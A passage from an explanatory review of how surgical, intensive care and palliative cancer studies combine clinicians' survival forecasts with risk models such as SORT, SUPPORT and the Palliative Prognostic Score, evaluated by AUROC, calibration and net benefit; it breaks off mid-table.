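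The teams also recorded how they had arrived at each estimate. For 17,845 patients, 188 of whom died, they had used only their own judgement, the ASA grade or both. In this group, the clinicians' estimates had an AUROC of 0.886 and SORT's had 0.900, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A logistic regression combining the two reached 0.920, significantly better than either alone. The gain in discrimination was modest. Out of every 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, SORT ranks about 10 in the wrong order and the combination ranks about 8 in the wrong order.

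The fitted rule is

log-odds of death = −6.403 + 0.04028 × (SORT risk in %) + (coefficient for the clinician's range)

For a patient with a SORT risk of 4% whose team chose 10.1–50%, the sum is −6.403 + 0.161 + 4.156 = −2.086, which corresponds to odds of 0.124 and a risk of 11%. If the team had chosen "under 1%", the coefficient would be 0 and the risk 0.2%. The table gives the published coefficients and the resulting risks for three SORT scores. The lowest score, 0.4%, was the median in the study.

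| Clinician's range | Coefficient | Pooled risk, SORT 0.4% | Pooled risk, SORT 4% | Pooled risk, SORT 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0 | 0.17% | 0.19% | 0.37% |
| 1–2.5% | 1.487 | 0.74% | 0.85% | 1.6% |
| 2.6–5% | 2.365 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 5.1–10% | 3.074 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| 10.1–50% | 4.156 | 9.7% | 11.0% | 19.1% |
| Over 50% | 5.028 | 20.4% | 22.9% | 36.1% |

Most of the pooled risks are below the clinician's own range because the clinicians were too pessimistic. SORT was also too pessimistic, though the Royal College of Anaesthetists (2022) describes the clinicians as worse. The rule can go below both forecasts because both tended to be too high. For example, suppose the clinician says "under 1%", which the study treated as 0.5% when checking calibration, and SORT gives 4%. A plain average would be 2.3% and a log-odds average would be 1.4%, but the fitted rule gives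 0.2%.

The table also shows how little SORT affects the pooled risk. Down the middle column, the pooled risk rises from 0.2% to 23% as the clinician chooses higher ranges. Across any row, a fiftyfold increase in the SORT score roughly doubles it. Moving from the lowest clinician range to the next has the same effect as adding 37 percentage points to the SORT score. If a team puts a patient's risk under 1%, the pooled risk reaches 1% only if the SORT score exceeds 45%.

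On its own, SORT ranked patients as well as the clinicians did, so its small effect in the pooled formula doesn't mean it has almost nothing to add. The imbalance probably arises partly because Wong and colleagues entered SORT as a percentage. Each extra percentage point therefore multiplies the pooled odds of death by 1.04, whether the score rises from 0.4% to 1.4% or from 50% to 51%, even though the first change more than triples the predicted risk and the second barely alters it. Half of the SNAP-2 patients had SORT scores between 0.2% and 1.6%, and moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises the pooled odds by only 6%.

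Using SORT's log-odds in the regression would change the pooled forecasts for these patients. A rise in SORT from 0.4% to 4% adds 2.34 to its log-odds. If those log-odds had a weight of 0.5, the rise would multiply the pooled odds by 3.2, compared with 1.16 under the published rule. The weight of 0.5 is a guess, and the true weight might be smaller because clinicians already know the patient's age and the urgency of the operation. The study's raw data are public, so anyone could fit the alternative and see whether it does better.

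SORT counts for little in the combination but still improved the ranking, because even a tiny contribution from it breaks ties between patients. The clinicians' forecasts came in six ranges, so thousands of patients were tied, and AUROC depends only on order. For most patients, the fitted rule in effect sorts by the clinician's range and then by SORT within each range. If the clinicians had given exact percentages, some of the gain over their forecasts might have been possible without SORT.

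### Testing on new patients

A regression tends to perform better on the patients used to fit it than on new ones. Its average forecast for the original patients automatically equals their death rate, and its weights partly reflect chance features of that group. SNAP-2 corrected for this with a bootstrap. The team drew 1,000 random samples from its patients, refitted the rule to each, and measured how much better the refitted rule did on its sample than on the full group. The figure of 0.920 includes this correction. With 188 deaths and only six coefficients besides the constant, severe overfitting was unlikely anyway.

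A bootstrap cannot show how the rule will do in other hospitals or other years. It also doesn't make the comparison of calibration fair, because the combined rule was adjusted to these patients and the clinicians' forecasts and SORT's were not. Wong and colleagues report that the combination improved on the clinicians largely by correctly moving patients to lower risks. Correcting the clinicians' pessimism alone would have done much of that. The AUROC comparison is the best evidence in the study that combining the forecasts helped, because lowering every patient's forecast doesn't change how the patients are ranked.

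Two groups have since tested the combined rule, now called SORT v2, on new patients. Gwilym, Pallmann and colleagues (2022), in *Short-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation*, used the 537 PERCEIVE patients, about 10% of whom died within 30 days. Yang and colleagues set out the results:

| Forecaster | AUROC | Average forecast ÷ actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 0.79 | 1.81 |
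| Trainees | 0.70 | 2.16 |
| SORT | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| SORT v2 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The combination ranked patients by risk better than SORT and the trainees did, but not better than the consultants. It was better calibrated than all of them, as one might hope when one forecaster's estimates are far too high and the other's far too low. Gwilym and colleagues concluded that it was the best method of predicting death, but its Brier score of 0.082 was only slightly better than the score of about 0.09 from giving every patient a 10% risk. Amputation was also a hard test for the rule, because vascular surgery was the one specialty in which it had been poorly calibrated in SNAP-2 itself.

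The other test is much weaker. *Validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) and SORT v2* (Karamolegkou, Fergadi and colleagues, 2023) covers 212 patients who had surgery for pancreatic cancer at one Greek hospital. Both versions of SORT had an AUROC of 0.98, and both predicted four deaths when there were seven. Seven deaths are far too few to tell whether the clinician's estimate improved the predictions. The records went back to 2015, five years before SORT v2 existed, and the study does not report when clinicians made the estimates that the rule requires. If they made them afterwards, they may have known who had died.

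SORT without the clinician's estimate has a better record. In *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality*, it had an AUROC of 0.91 and good calibration among 17,965 Swedish patients. The combined rule has been in the public calculator since 2020, but nobody appears to have tested it on a similar scale. *The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)*, a web page from NCEPOD, the British body that helped develop the score, recommends that senior members of the surgical team supply the clinician's estimate.

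Other surgical combinations look promising, but the studies are small. Yang and colleagues found five combinations, counting SORT v2 in PERCEIVE. All five discriminated better than the score alone, by 0.04 on average, and three also discriminated better than the surgeons. The confidence intervals, where reported, overlapped heavily. In a study of 216 patients, trainees' forecasts of complications were barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56), yet adding them appeared to raise a score's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.87. That increase looks more like noise or overfitting than insight from the trainees.

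**Unblinded clinicians.** The SNAP-2 teams did not have to forecast before seeing other information, and some may have had a score in mind when they reported using only their judgement. Wong and colleagues found that clinicians who openly used a risk tool had an AUROC of 0.88, about the same as those who did not. This doesn't rule out the problem, although they took it to, because a clinician who simply copied SORT would also have scored about 0.90. An AUROC for the clinician alone can't show whether the clinician's forecast contains anything the model's lacks, which is what matters for pooling.

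The problem may grow once a rule is in use. The SNAP-2 weights suit clinicians who haven't seen the SORT score. If a hospital shows clinicians the score before asking for their estimates, their forecasts will move towards it, and those weights will no longer fit.

**Rare outcomes.** Only about 1% of the patients in the SNAP-2 comparison died, so forecasting survival for everyone would have been right 99% of the time. Discrimination can also look misleadingly good in such a group, because many of the pairs compare a dying emergency patient with a healthy person having a routine operation. Among 12,985 higher-risk patients, SORT's AUROC was 0.88 rather than 0.90, and the clinicians' was 0.85 rather than 0.89. These results are still good, and they are more relevant to a doctor deciding between two ill patients. Because deaths were rare, most of the 17,845 patients add little information about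 the weights, which depend largely on the 188 deaths.

A pooling rule's calibration can drift after it is fitted. SORT's developers built it from operations in 2010, and by 2017 it was overestimating risk. *Perioperative risk scores* attributes this to drift, which occurs as care improves and the old death rates stop applying. Clinicians' forecasts can change too. In one study in Yang and colleagues' review, surgeons' AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.90 on the next group of patients after they learned how their earlier patients had fared. A weight fitted to the surgeons' earlier forecasts would then be too low.

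The simplest fix is to refit the constant on recent patients and keep the other coefficients unchanged. If deaths halve for every kind of surgery, subtracting 0.69 from the constant in the SNAP-2 formula roughly halves every low risk. This won't help if the rule's predictions are too high for one kind of surgery and too low for another, as the results for amputation and pancreatic surgery suggest they may be. In *The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool*, Protopapa, Simpson and Moonesinghe (2025) call for further external validation and recalibration of the score they developed.

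### Net benefit

Whether a hospital should use the combined rule depends on which patients it would treat differently, and even a well-tested gain in AUROC doesn't show that. Protopapa and colleagues give two thresholds that British hospitals use after surgery. Patients with a risk of at least 1% may benefit from enhanced care, and those above 5% from critical care. A patient with a SORT risk of 4% is below the critical care threshold on the score alone, but above it if the team chose 10.1–50% and the pooled risk is 11%. If the team chose "under 1%", the same patient would go to an ordinary ward.

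*Net benefit* puts a value on such changes. It counts the patients whom a rule correctly labels high-risk and subtracts the false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by the odds at the chosen threshold:

Net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here N is the number of patients and t is the threshold, which determines the weight given to a false positive. A hospital that offers critical care once the risk of death reaches 5% is willing to treat 19 patients who would have survived anyway to reach one who would have died, so a false positive counts one nineteenth as much as a true positive.

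In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 14 will die. At the 5% threshold, rule A flags 100 patients, including 10 of the 14, and rule B flags 180, including 11. The net benefit of A is 0.010 − 0.090/19 = 0.0053, and that of B is 0.011 − 0.169/19 = 0.0021. B finds one more patient who will die but raises 79 more false alarms, and the hospital has said it would accept only 19. Flagging nobody scores 0 and flagging everybody scores −0.038, so at this threshold flagging everybody is worse than having no rule. If each rule flagged the same patients as before at a 1% threshold, B would score slightly higher than A, because each false alarm would be weighted by 1/99 instead of 1/19.

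Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds because hospitals use different ones. In SNAP-2, the combined rule had a higher net benefit than SORT alone at almost every threshold. Above a threshold of about 10%, the two older scores had negative net benefit, so a hospital would have done better to ignore them. Net benefit is sensitive to calibration, so some of the combined rule's advantage may again have come from recalibration.

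The measure also rests on the assumption that finding a high-risk patient is useful. A flagged patient who dies counts as a success for the rule, whether or not critical care could have helped. Finding out whether a rule saves lives requires a trial in which some hospitals use it and others don't.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

All of these tests compare forecasts with outcomes, but clinicians' forecasts also affect those outcomes. In surgery this will often make good forecasts look bad. A team that thinks a patient is likely to die may arrange a critical care bed, and if the extra care saves the patient, the forecast looks too pessimistic. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the clinicians' calibration in SNAP-2.

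Withdrawal of life support has the opposite effect. Suppose a doctor gives 100 patients a 90% risk of death, when 70% would die with full treatment. If the doctor withdraws life support from 50 of them, all 50 die, and so do 35 of the rest. The death rate is 85%, so a forecast that was 20 points too high appears to be only 5 points too high. A regression fitted to these records would give the doctor's forecast too much weight, because the doctor's own decisions helped make it come true. The pooled forecasts for future patients would then be too pessimistic as well.

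When clinicians act on a model's forecast, they can reinforce its errors. *Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage* points out that deaths after withdrawal of care strengthen the apparent link between a poor score and a poor outcome, which may encourage doctors to rely on the score more. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group, they stop receiving ECMO and their survival gets worse. Even if the technology improves enough to save them, the hospital will have no data showing this.

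It is hard to measure how often this happens, because the mistakes are invisible. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest, whose doctors and family withdraw treatment because his prognosis is poor. The decision may well be reasonable, but nobody will find out if the prognosis was wrong.

The best evidence on self-fulfilling errors comes from patients who stayed on treatment despite a poor prognosis, and it is mixed. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of severe brain injury, cites cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patients recovered well. It also cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible coma score had a favourable outcome six months later. By contrast, *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients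 with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports on a centre that usually observed patients for at least seven days after a cardiac arrest before deciding. Some patients with poor findings stayed on treatment, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery among them. Self-fulfilling errors may therefore be rare when doctors wait and use several kinds of test. But doctors often withdraw treatment within days of admission, and the Neurocritical Care Society, an American professional body, recommends waiting at least 72 hours.

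Researchers fitting a pool can limit the effect of self-fulfilling forecasts. Max-ICH, a score for bleeding in the brain, was developed using only patients who had received maximal treatment, leaving out those with early limits on care. That removes the most obvious self-fulfilling deaths, although the remaining patients probably had more hopeful doctors. Wong and colleagues suggest taking forecasts from clinicians who aren't treating the patient. These clinicians cannot make their own forecasts come true, but they may also know less about the patient, and that knowledge is the main reason for including a clinician in the pool. At a minimum, a study should report how many patients died after a decision to limit treatment, and whether the combination still beats both forecasters when those patients are excluded.

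## Results in intensive care and other serious illness

In SNAP-2, clinicians and the SORT score were about equally good at ranking surgical patients by risk, and combining them helped slightly. Most of those patients were at low risk, and it is harder to tell which of two people on ventilators will survive. Doctors and models are often about equally good at that too, so combining their forecasts should also help.

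### Adding a model's forecast to a doctor's

The largest study to combine physicians' and a model's prognoses was SUPPORT, which followed seriously ill adults at five American academic hospitals. Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995), in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, built a model on 4,301 patients and evaluated it on 4,028 others. The model estimated survival over 180 days from the patient's diagnosis, age, neurological function, cancer status, days in hospital before joining the study and 11 physiological measurements. Researchers recorded the measurements and asked physicians for their estimates on the same day, the third of the study, so neither forecast had the advantage of later information.

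On the new patients, the model and the physicians each had an AUROC of 0.78, and the combination reached 0.82. The combination made nearly a fifth fewer mistakes than the model in ranking pairs of patients, about the same reduction as in SNAP-2. When Knaus and colleagues replaced their physiology score with the one from APACHE III, an established intensive care system, instead of adding the physicians' estimates, the model's AUROC stayed at 0.78.

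The combination was also better at identifying patients who were very likely to live or very likely to die. This matters to families because a forecast of a 50% chance of survival does little to help them decide about treatment. We would expect this improvement if the physicians' and the model's forecasts were based on partly separate evidence.

Overfitting is unlikely to explain much of the gain, even if Knaus and colleagues fitted the combination to the same 4,028 patients they scored it on, because that is a large sample for a rule that weighs only two forecasts. The study's age is a bigger problem. Treatment has changed a lot since 1995, so a hospital would need to refit the weights before using the rule.

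The physicians and the model shared some errors. Zhong and Lynn, in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, reanalysed 1,757 SUPPORT patients with advanced cancer, for whom 484 physicians had given forecasts. Across the whole group, the average forecasts of the physicians and the model were almost identical to each other and to actual survival at both two and six months. Within each of the three diagnoses, the physicians' average was within 9% of actual survival and the model's was within 3%, and the two always erred in the same direction. Pooling the forecasts therefore could not have helped much by cancelling opposite biases. Any gain had to come from individual patients for whom one forecast drew on information that the other lacked.

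Physicians and models both seem to have failed to predict some deaths. According to *Prognoses of Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients on the Days Before Death*, the model's median forecast for SUPPORT patients a week before death was a 51% chance of living two more months. On the day before death, it was still 17% overall and 62% for patients with heart failure. Physicians' median forecasts were not much different. Looking only at patients who died makes any forecaster seem too hopeful, since about half of patients with a well-calibrated forecast of 51% will die within two months. Even so, averaging the two forecasts would not have warned the heart failure patients' families that death was near.

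In SUPPORT the two forecasters were equally good, but a weaker model can also help. Minne, Toma and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models*, compared forecasts of hospital death on each day from the second to the seventh of a stay in a Dutch intensive care unit. Their models used SAPS II, a severity score from admission, and patterns in the patient's daily SOFA scores, which rate how badly the organs are failing. The results varied by day:

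| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.78–0.79 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Models without physicians' forecasts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Models with physicians' forecasts | 0.80–0.83 | 0.13–0.16 |

The physicians ranked patients clearly better than the models did, and they had information that the models lacked. The combination was still significantly better than either alone.

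The combined models received the mean and maximum of the physicians' forecasts for each patient, and how the forecasts had changed. Some of the gain may therefore have come from smoothing several days of forecasts, which would help even if the organ scores added nothing. A regression using only the physicians' forecasts would have separated the two effects, but the study did not include one.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. An earlier paper, *Repeated Prognosis in the Intensive Care* (Minne, de Jonge and Abu-Hanna, 2011), reported AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.88 for the combination, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 for physicians and 0.70 to 0.80 for the models. In the results reported two years later, the combination's highest daily AUROC was 0.83, down from 0.88. The later figures vary less from day to day and are probably more reliable.

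Combining forecasts can add less when both forecasters are already excellent. *Combining physician's subjective and physiology-based objective mortality risk predictions* (Marcin, 2000) studied 642 admissions to a children's intensive care unit. PRISM III, a score based on the child's physiology, had an AUROC of 0.924. The staff's AUROCs ranged from 0.870 for fellows (doctors training in a specialty) to 0.953 for attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge). Combining the score with the staff's forecasts, weighted by how certain the staff said they were, ranked patients better than the score or any staff group did alone. But the p-values for the comparisons with staff were as high as 0.09, so chance could account for some of the improvement.

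### Would a second doctor have helped as much?

All of these studies compared a combination of two forecasters with a single forecaster. Averaging works the same way whether the second forecaster is a model or another doctor, so a gain from adding a model might simply be the gain from a second opinion.

Winkler and Poses (1993), in *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, combined survival forecasts from four types of physician, without a model. They averaged the forecasts for each patient in twos, threes and fours, and larger combinations did better on average on every measure. The best combination, however, was the pair of physician types that did best individually. Adding the two weaker types to that pair made the forecasts worse, as the variance formula predicts when the weaker forecasters' errors are large enough or too similar to everyone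 else's.

An earlier study gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Are two (inexperienced) heads better than one (experienced) head?* (1990), Poses and colleagues collected independent forecasts for 269 intensive care admissions from a junior doctor, a fellow and an attending physician.

| Forecaster | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor | 0.126 | 0.83 |
| Fellow | 0.127 | 0.85 |
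| Attending physician | 0.119 | 0.86 |
| Average of junior doctor and fellow | 0.117 | 0.85 |

Averaging the forecasts of the two less experienced doctors, the junior doctor and the fellow, gave a Brier score about 7% lower than the better of their individual scores and slightly lower than the attending's. If we ignore any bias, these scores imply a correlation of about 0.85 between the junior doctors' and fellows' errors. That is high, but a plain average could still beat both because their errors were almost the same size. The average beat both on the Brier score but only equalled the fellow on ranking. Much of the benefit probably came from moderating forecasts that were too extreme, which Poses and colleagues mention as a known advantage of averaging.

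A Dutch study found a gain in ranking similar to SUPPORT's 0.04 without using a model, so a second doctor might have improved SUPPORT's ranking as much as the model did. Cox, Onrust and colleagues (2021), in *The simple observational critical care studies*, asked a medical or nursing student, a nurse and a physician whether each newly admitted patient would survive. The three answered independently within three hours of admission to intensive care. The study covered 827 patients, though not all of them had all three answers. For survival to six months, the AUROC was 0.62 for students, 0.66 for nurses and 0.68 for physicians. Counting how many of the three predicted death gave an AUROC of 0.72. For death in hospital, the count reached 0.70, against 0.68 for physicians.

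At six months, adding a nurse's and a student's answers to the physicians' improved on the physicians alone by 0.04, the same amount the SUPPORT model added. This comparison overstates the value of the nurse and the student, because yes-or-no answers leave many patients tied and counting three answers breaks many of those ties. If the physicians had given percentages, as in SUPPORT, the extra answers would probably have helped less.

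These results weaken the common explanation that combinations work because doctors and models draw on different information. To test that explanation, researchers would have to compare a doctor and a model with two doctors, on the same patients. The model is still useful, since a hospital may find it easier to calculate a score for every patient than to get a second doctor's independent forecast, especially at night.

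### When the staff and the score disagree

A second opinion from the same ward may not correct a tendency to underestimate survival. *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* (Boeck, Pargger and colleagues, 2023) reports the BioVent study, which followed 961 patients in five intensive care units in Austria, France and Switzerland. A nurse, a junior doctor and an attending physician each marked the patient's chance of surviving 28 days on a line from 0 to 100%. When they put that chance between 0 and 60%, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher. For example, about 40% of the patients given a 20% chance survived.

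Nurses and doctors were similarly pessimistic, and so were staff at different hospitals, so averaging their forecasts would have left most of the bias in place. The bias in BioVent may also have been larger than it appeared. *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* links physicians' forecasts of less than 10% survival with more frequent withdrawal of life support, which could have made some of the pessimistic forecasts come true. Winkler and Poses, however, found all four of their groups reasonably well calibrated, so a hospital should check its own clinicians' calibration before correcting their forecasts by 20 points.

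Despite their pessimism, the staff ranked patients well. The AUROC was 0.74 for nurses, 0.78 for junior doctors and 0.75 for attending physicians. Boeck and colleagues had also recorded 62 objective markers, from age and diagnoses to blood tests. They built several models from the first half of each hospital's patients and tested them on the second half. In that test, the models using all the markers scored between 0.67 and 0.72. The much older SAPS II scored 0.71. The staff had access to all but three of the markers on the day they made their forecasts, which may be one reason the models had no advantage.

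Boeck and colleagues wrote that combining judgement with objective measures improved discrimination and reduced the pessimism. They sorted patients into three bands by the staff's estimate of survival (0–33%, 33–66% and 66–100%), then divided each band into thirds by SAPS II score. In every band, patients with low SAPS II risk survived significantly more often than those with high risk. But the researchers did not fit a pooled forecast for each patient, so there is no AUROC or Brier score to compare with the staff's.

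The bands are also wide. Suppose a doctor gives one patient a 5% chance of survival and another 30%. Both fall into the lowest band, but the first patient is probably sicker and has a worse SAPS II score. SAPS II would then appear to add information within the band, even if it only repeated a distinction the doctor had already made. Using the exact forecasts in a regression would have avoided this.

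Boeck and colleagues interpret disagreement between staff and score as a sign of uncertainty. If both indicate high risk, each supports the other. If the staff expect death but SAPS II doesn't predict it, they advise treating the staff's forecast with caution, because acting on it could lead to an avoidable death if it is wrong. This is sensible, although disagreement alone doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

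A study of older people with diabetes shows more exactly what disagreement can mean. O'Hanlon, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Life Expectancy Predictions for Older Diabetic Patients as Estimated by Physicians*, asked 63 physicians in Chicago how many years each of 447 patients would live. The researchers ran their own simulation of each patient's diabetes and other risks 1,000 times to get a second estimate. The forecasts had a practical use, since an American guideline recommends looser control of blood sugar for patients with five years or less to live. The benefits of strict control take about nine years to appear. Within five years, 108 patients (24%) died. Their published counts give the death rate for each combination of forecasts:

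| Who predicted death within five years | Patients | Died within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 232 | 12% |
| Model only | 75 | 31% |
| Physician only | 78 | 37% |
| Both | 62 | 45% |

The physician and the model disagreed on a third of the patients. Roughly one in three of those patients died, whether it was the physician or the model that had predicted death, so neither forecast should have been ignored. Agreement was also far from conclusive, because more than half of the patients whom both expected to die within five years were still alive.

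O'Hanlon and colleagues combined physicians' and the model's forecasts with an "and" rule, an "or" rule and a simple average of the two life expectancies. The average had the highest AUROC, at 0.73, compared with 0.69 for physicians alone and 0.68 for the model alone. The "or" rule scored 0.67 and the "and" rule 0.58.

That ranking of the rules is misleading because the average, the physicians and the model were scored on forecasts in years, while the "and" and "or" rules give only a yes or no. If every forecast is reduced to yes or no at five years, the AUROC is the mean of the share of deaths predicted and the share of survivors predicted to live. The physicians then score 0.64, and the model and the average both score 0.61. The "or" rule scores highest, at 0.67, although it wrongly predicts death for 40% of the survivors.

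The average did badly at that cut-off because averaging makes short forecasts less common. If one forecast is three years and the other is nine, the average is six, which no longer counts as limited life expectancy. Only about 80 patients had an average forecast of five years or less, compared with 140 for the physicians' forecasts and 137 for the model's. A clinic that used the average would do better with a new cut-off than with the guideline's.

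When the forecasts stayed in years, the average did better than both the physicians and the model, but the study was small and the differences were not statistically significant. Nobody fitted the average to the patients' outcomes, so it can't have gained from overfitting. The physicians often answered in multiples of five, so the average may have improved on them partly by breaking ties between patients. That doesn't explain its gain over the model, whose forecasts were spread much more evenly.

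### How much of the gain is left

| Study | Patients and outcome | Clinicians' AUROC | Model's AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knaus and colleagues (SUPPORT) | 4,028 seriously ill adults, survival to 180 days | equal to the model | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Minne and colleagues (2013) | intensive care days 2–7, death in hospital | 0.78–0.79 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.80–0.83 |
| Marcin | 642 children in intensive care, death | 0.87–0.95 | 0.92 | higher than either, some p-values up to 0.09 |
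| Boeck and colleagues (BioVent) | 961 ventilated patients, survival to 28 days | 0.74–0.78 | 0.67–0.72 | no pooled forecast |
| O'Hanlon and colleagues | 447 older people with diabetes, death within 5 years | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Winkler and Poses | intensive care patients, survival | four types of physician | no model | better on average with each forecast added |
| Poses and colleagues | 269 intensive care admissions, survival in hospital | 0.83 and 0.85 | no model | 0.85 |
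| Cox and colleagues | 827 intensive care patients, death within 6 months | 0.62–0.68 | no model | 0.72 |

Nearly all of SUPPORT's gain looks real, because the sample was large and the gain was in ranking, which recalibration cannot explain. The Dutch combination beat the physicians by between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the day, and smoothing the physicians' forecasts probably accounts for some of that. Chance could explain all of the diabetes result, though it is somewhat reassuring that a plain average gained 0.04, the same as SUPPORT's combination. BioVent provides good evidence that staff can be too pessimistic, but no evidence that a combined forecast beats theirs.

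In the intensive care studies, the combination's improvement over the doctors alone is more reliable than its improvement over the model alone, because self-fulfilling forecasts exaggerate only the second.

It is unclear how much of that improvement a second doctor could have provided. BioVent could help answer this because its data include forecasts from a nurse and two doctors, as well as the information needed for a SAPS II score. Researchers could fit one pool from a doctor and a nurse and another from the same doctor and SAPS II, then compare them on the second half of the patients. Boeck and colleagues offer the anonymised data on reasonable request.

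## Results from advanced cancer

People with advanced cancer often want to know how long they have left, and the answer affects whether they continue chemotherapy and when they move to a hospice. Doctors' forecasts for these patients have ranged in accuracy from little better than chance to nearly as good as a model's. Adding a doctor's forecast to a model's has therefore improved the forecast in some studies and made it worse in at least one.

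### How well clinicians forecast

*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) covers 42 studies of patients near the end of life, more than half of which included only people with cancer. When clinicians chose from a list of survival periods, they were right between 23% and 78% of the time. The number of options does not explain this range. In two studies that offered only two options, clinicians were right 78% of the time in one and 32% in the other, which is worse than chance. Clinicians tended to do better when researchers asked for the probability that a patient would survive to a given date. Their AUROCs were 0.74 to 0.78, but only four studies, including SUPPORT, asked for probabilities.

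Clinicians usually overestimate how long people with cancer will live. *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer* cites a radiotherapy trial in which doctors overestimated survival by three months on average. It also cites a commentary by Parkes, who wrote that doctors would have been slightly more accurate if they had halved all their forecasts.

Some of this optimism may come from the way researchers ask the question. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts for 1,833 palliative care patients in England and Wales. For each patient, a doctor and a nurse agreed on a forecast of days (under two weeks), weeks (two to eight) or months. They were right 62% of the time, and 503 of their 697 wrong forecasts overestimated survival. But the doctors showed almost no bias when they gave probabilities.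 On average, they gave patients a 58% chance of surviving for 30 days, and 60% did.

The same beliefs can produce both results. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of dying within days, a 45% chance of living for weeks and a 25% chance of living for months. The best single answer is "weeks", so a doctor who reasons like this will seldom say "days", even though many patients die that soon. Probabilities include information that the single answer omits, which makes them much more useful for pooling.

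### A score with the clinician built in

Italian researchers published the Palliative Prognostic Score in 1999. It combines the clinician's forecast of survival in weeks with the patient's ability to carry out daily activities, loss of appetite, breathlessness and two white blood cell measurements. Each contributes points to a total between 0 and 17.5, and a higher total means a worse prognosis. The clinician's forecast can contribute up to 8.5 points, almost half of the maximum, regardless of how accurate the clinician's forecasts are.

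Hui, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Clinician prediction of survival versus the Palliative Prognostic Score*, tested the parts of the score separately on 216 hospital patients. For survival to 30 days, the clinician's forecast had an AUROC of 0.57 and the other five items together had 0.78. The full score had 0.73, significantly worse than the score without the clinician's forecast.

We would expect roughly this result when a weak forecast gets so much weight. Suppose the two parts have normal distributions with the same spread and are uncorrelated among patients with the same outcome. Weighting them equally would then give an AUROC of 0.75. The best weights would give 0.79, with the clinician's forecast counting for less than a quarter as much as the other items. So even with the best weights, adding these clinicians' forecasts would have raised the AUROC by only about 0.01, while the fixed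 rule lowered it by 0.05.

The clinicians' forecasts were unusually poor, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.67 includes chance performance. Clinicians also did poorly in an earlier study by Hui, which White and colleagues reviewed, choosing the correct one of seven survival periods only 34% of the time. The score may have made the problem worse because it gives zero points to every forecast longer than 12 weeks. Half of the 216 patients lived for more than 15 weeks, so many of them probably had the same score of zero.

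Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues (2021) got a different result in a larger test, *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions*, which used the score on 1,592 of the patients in England and Wales. The score sorts patients into three groups by their chance of living 30 days. Using their own judgement, clinicians also assigned each of the same patients to one of these groups.

| Chance of living 30 days | Patients placed there by the score | Share who lived | Patients placed there by clinicians | Share who lived |
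|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | 794 | 87% | 790 | 85% |
| 30–70% | 655 | 47% | 593 | 49% |
| Under 30% | 143 | 15% | 209 | 23% |

These counts give an AUROC of 0.77 for the score and 0.76 for the clinicians. The score includes a clinician's forecast, so this combination did barely better than one of its inputs.

The results probably differ from Hui's mostly because the clinicians and patients were different. About 86% of the doctors in the larger study specialised in palliative care, and half of the patients died within 51 days, compared with 109 days in Hui's study. Stone and Vickerstaff's team also object that Hui and colleagues treated the score as a continuous number instead of using its three groups. That could affect how the score compares with clinicians, but it does not explain why the score did better without the clinicians' predictions than with them.

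Researchers can avoid the problem of a fixed weight by fitting the weight to data. Owusuaa, van der Padt-Pruijsten and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a Clinical Prediction Model for 1-Year Mortality*, studied 867 patients at six Dutch hospitals. Clinicians said whether they would be surprised if the patient died within the next year (the "surprise question"). Their answers alone had a c-statistic of 0.69, and three blood tests had 0.71. A regression combining the answers and the tests reached 0.77. Adding details such as age, pain and the spread of the cancer raised this to 0.78.

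Some of the gain over the clinicians came from breaking ties between their yes-or-no answers. Ties cannot explain the gain over the blood tests, because their results vary continuously. The clinicians also knew something the other measurements did not capture. Among otherwise similar patients, those whose death would not have surprised the clinician died at about 3.5 times the rate of the others.

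### An agreed forecast as the benchmark

Most studies compare a model with one clinician. The Prognosis in Palliative care Study (PiPS) was a harder test because it compared its models with a forecast agreed between a doctor and a nurse. They first made separate forecasts, then discussed any patient on whom they differed. The PiPS-A model uses symptoms and bedside observations, and PiPS-B adds blood tests. Neither model includes a clinician's forecast of survival, but both depend partly on clinical judgement because they use a clinician's rating of the patient's general health.

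Gwilliam and colleagues built the models on 1,018 patients in England. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reported the results of that study in *BMJ: Predictive model forecasts survival in those with advanced cancer*. Stone, Kalpakidou and colleagues (2021) then tested the models on the 1,833 patients described above, in *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)*. The table shows how often each forecast put a patient in the right category of days, weeks or months.

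| Forecast | First study | PiPS2 |
|---|---|---|
| PiPS-A | 59.6% | 56.2% |
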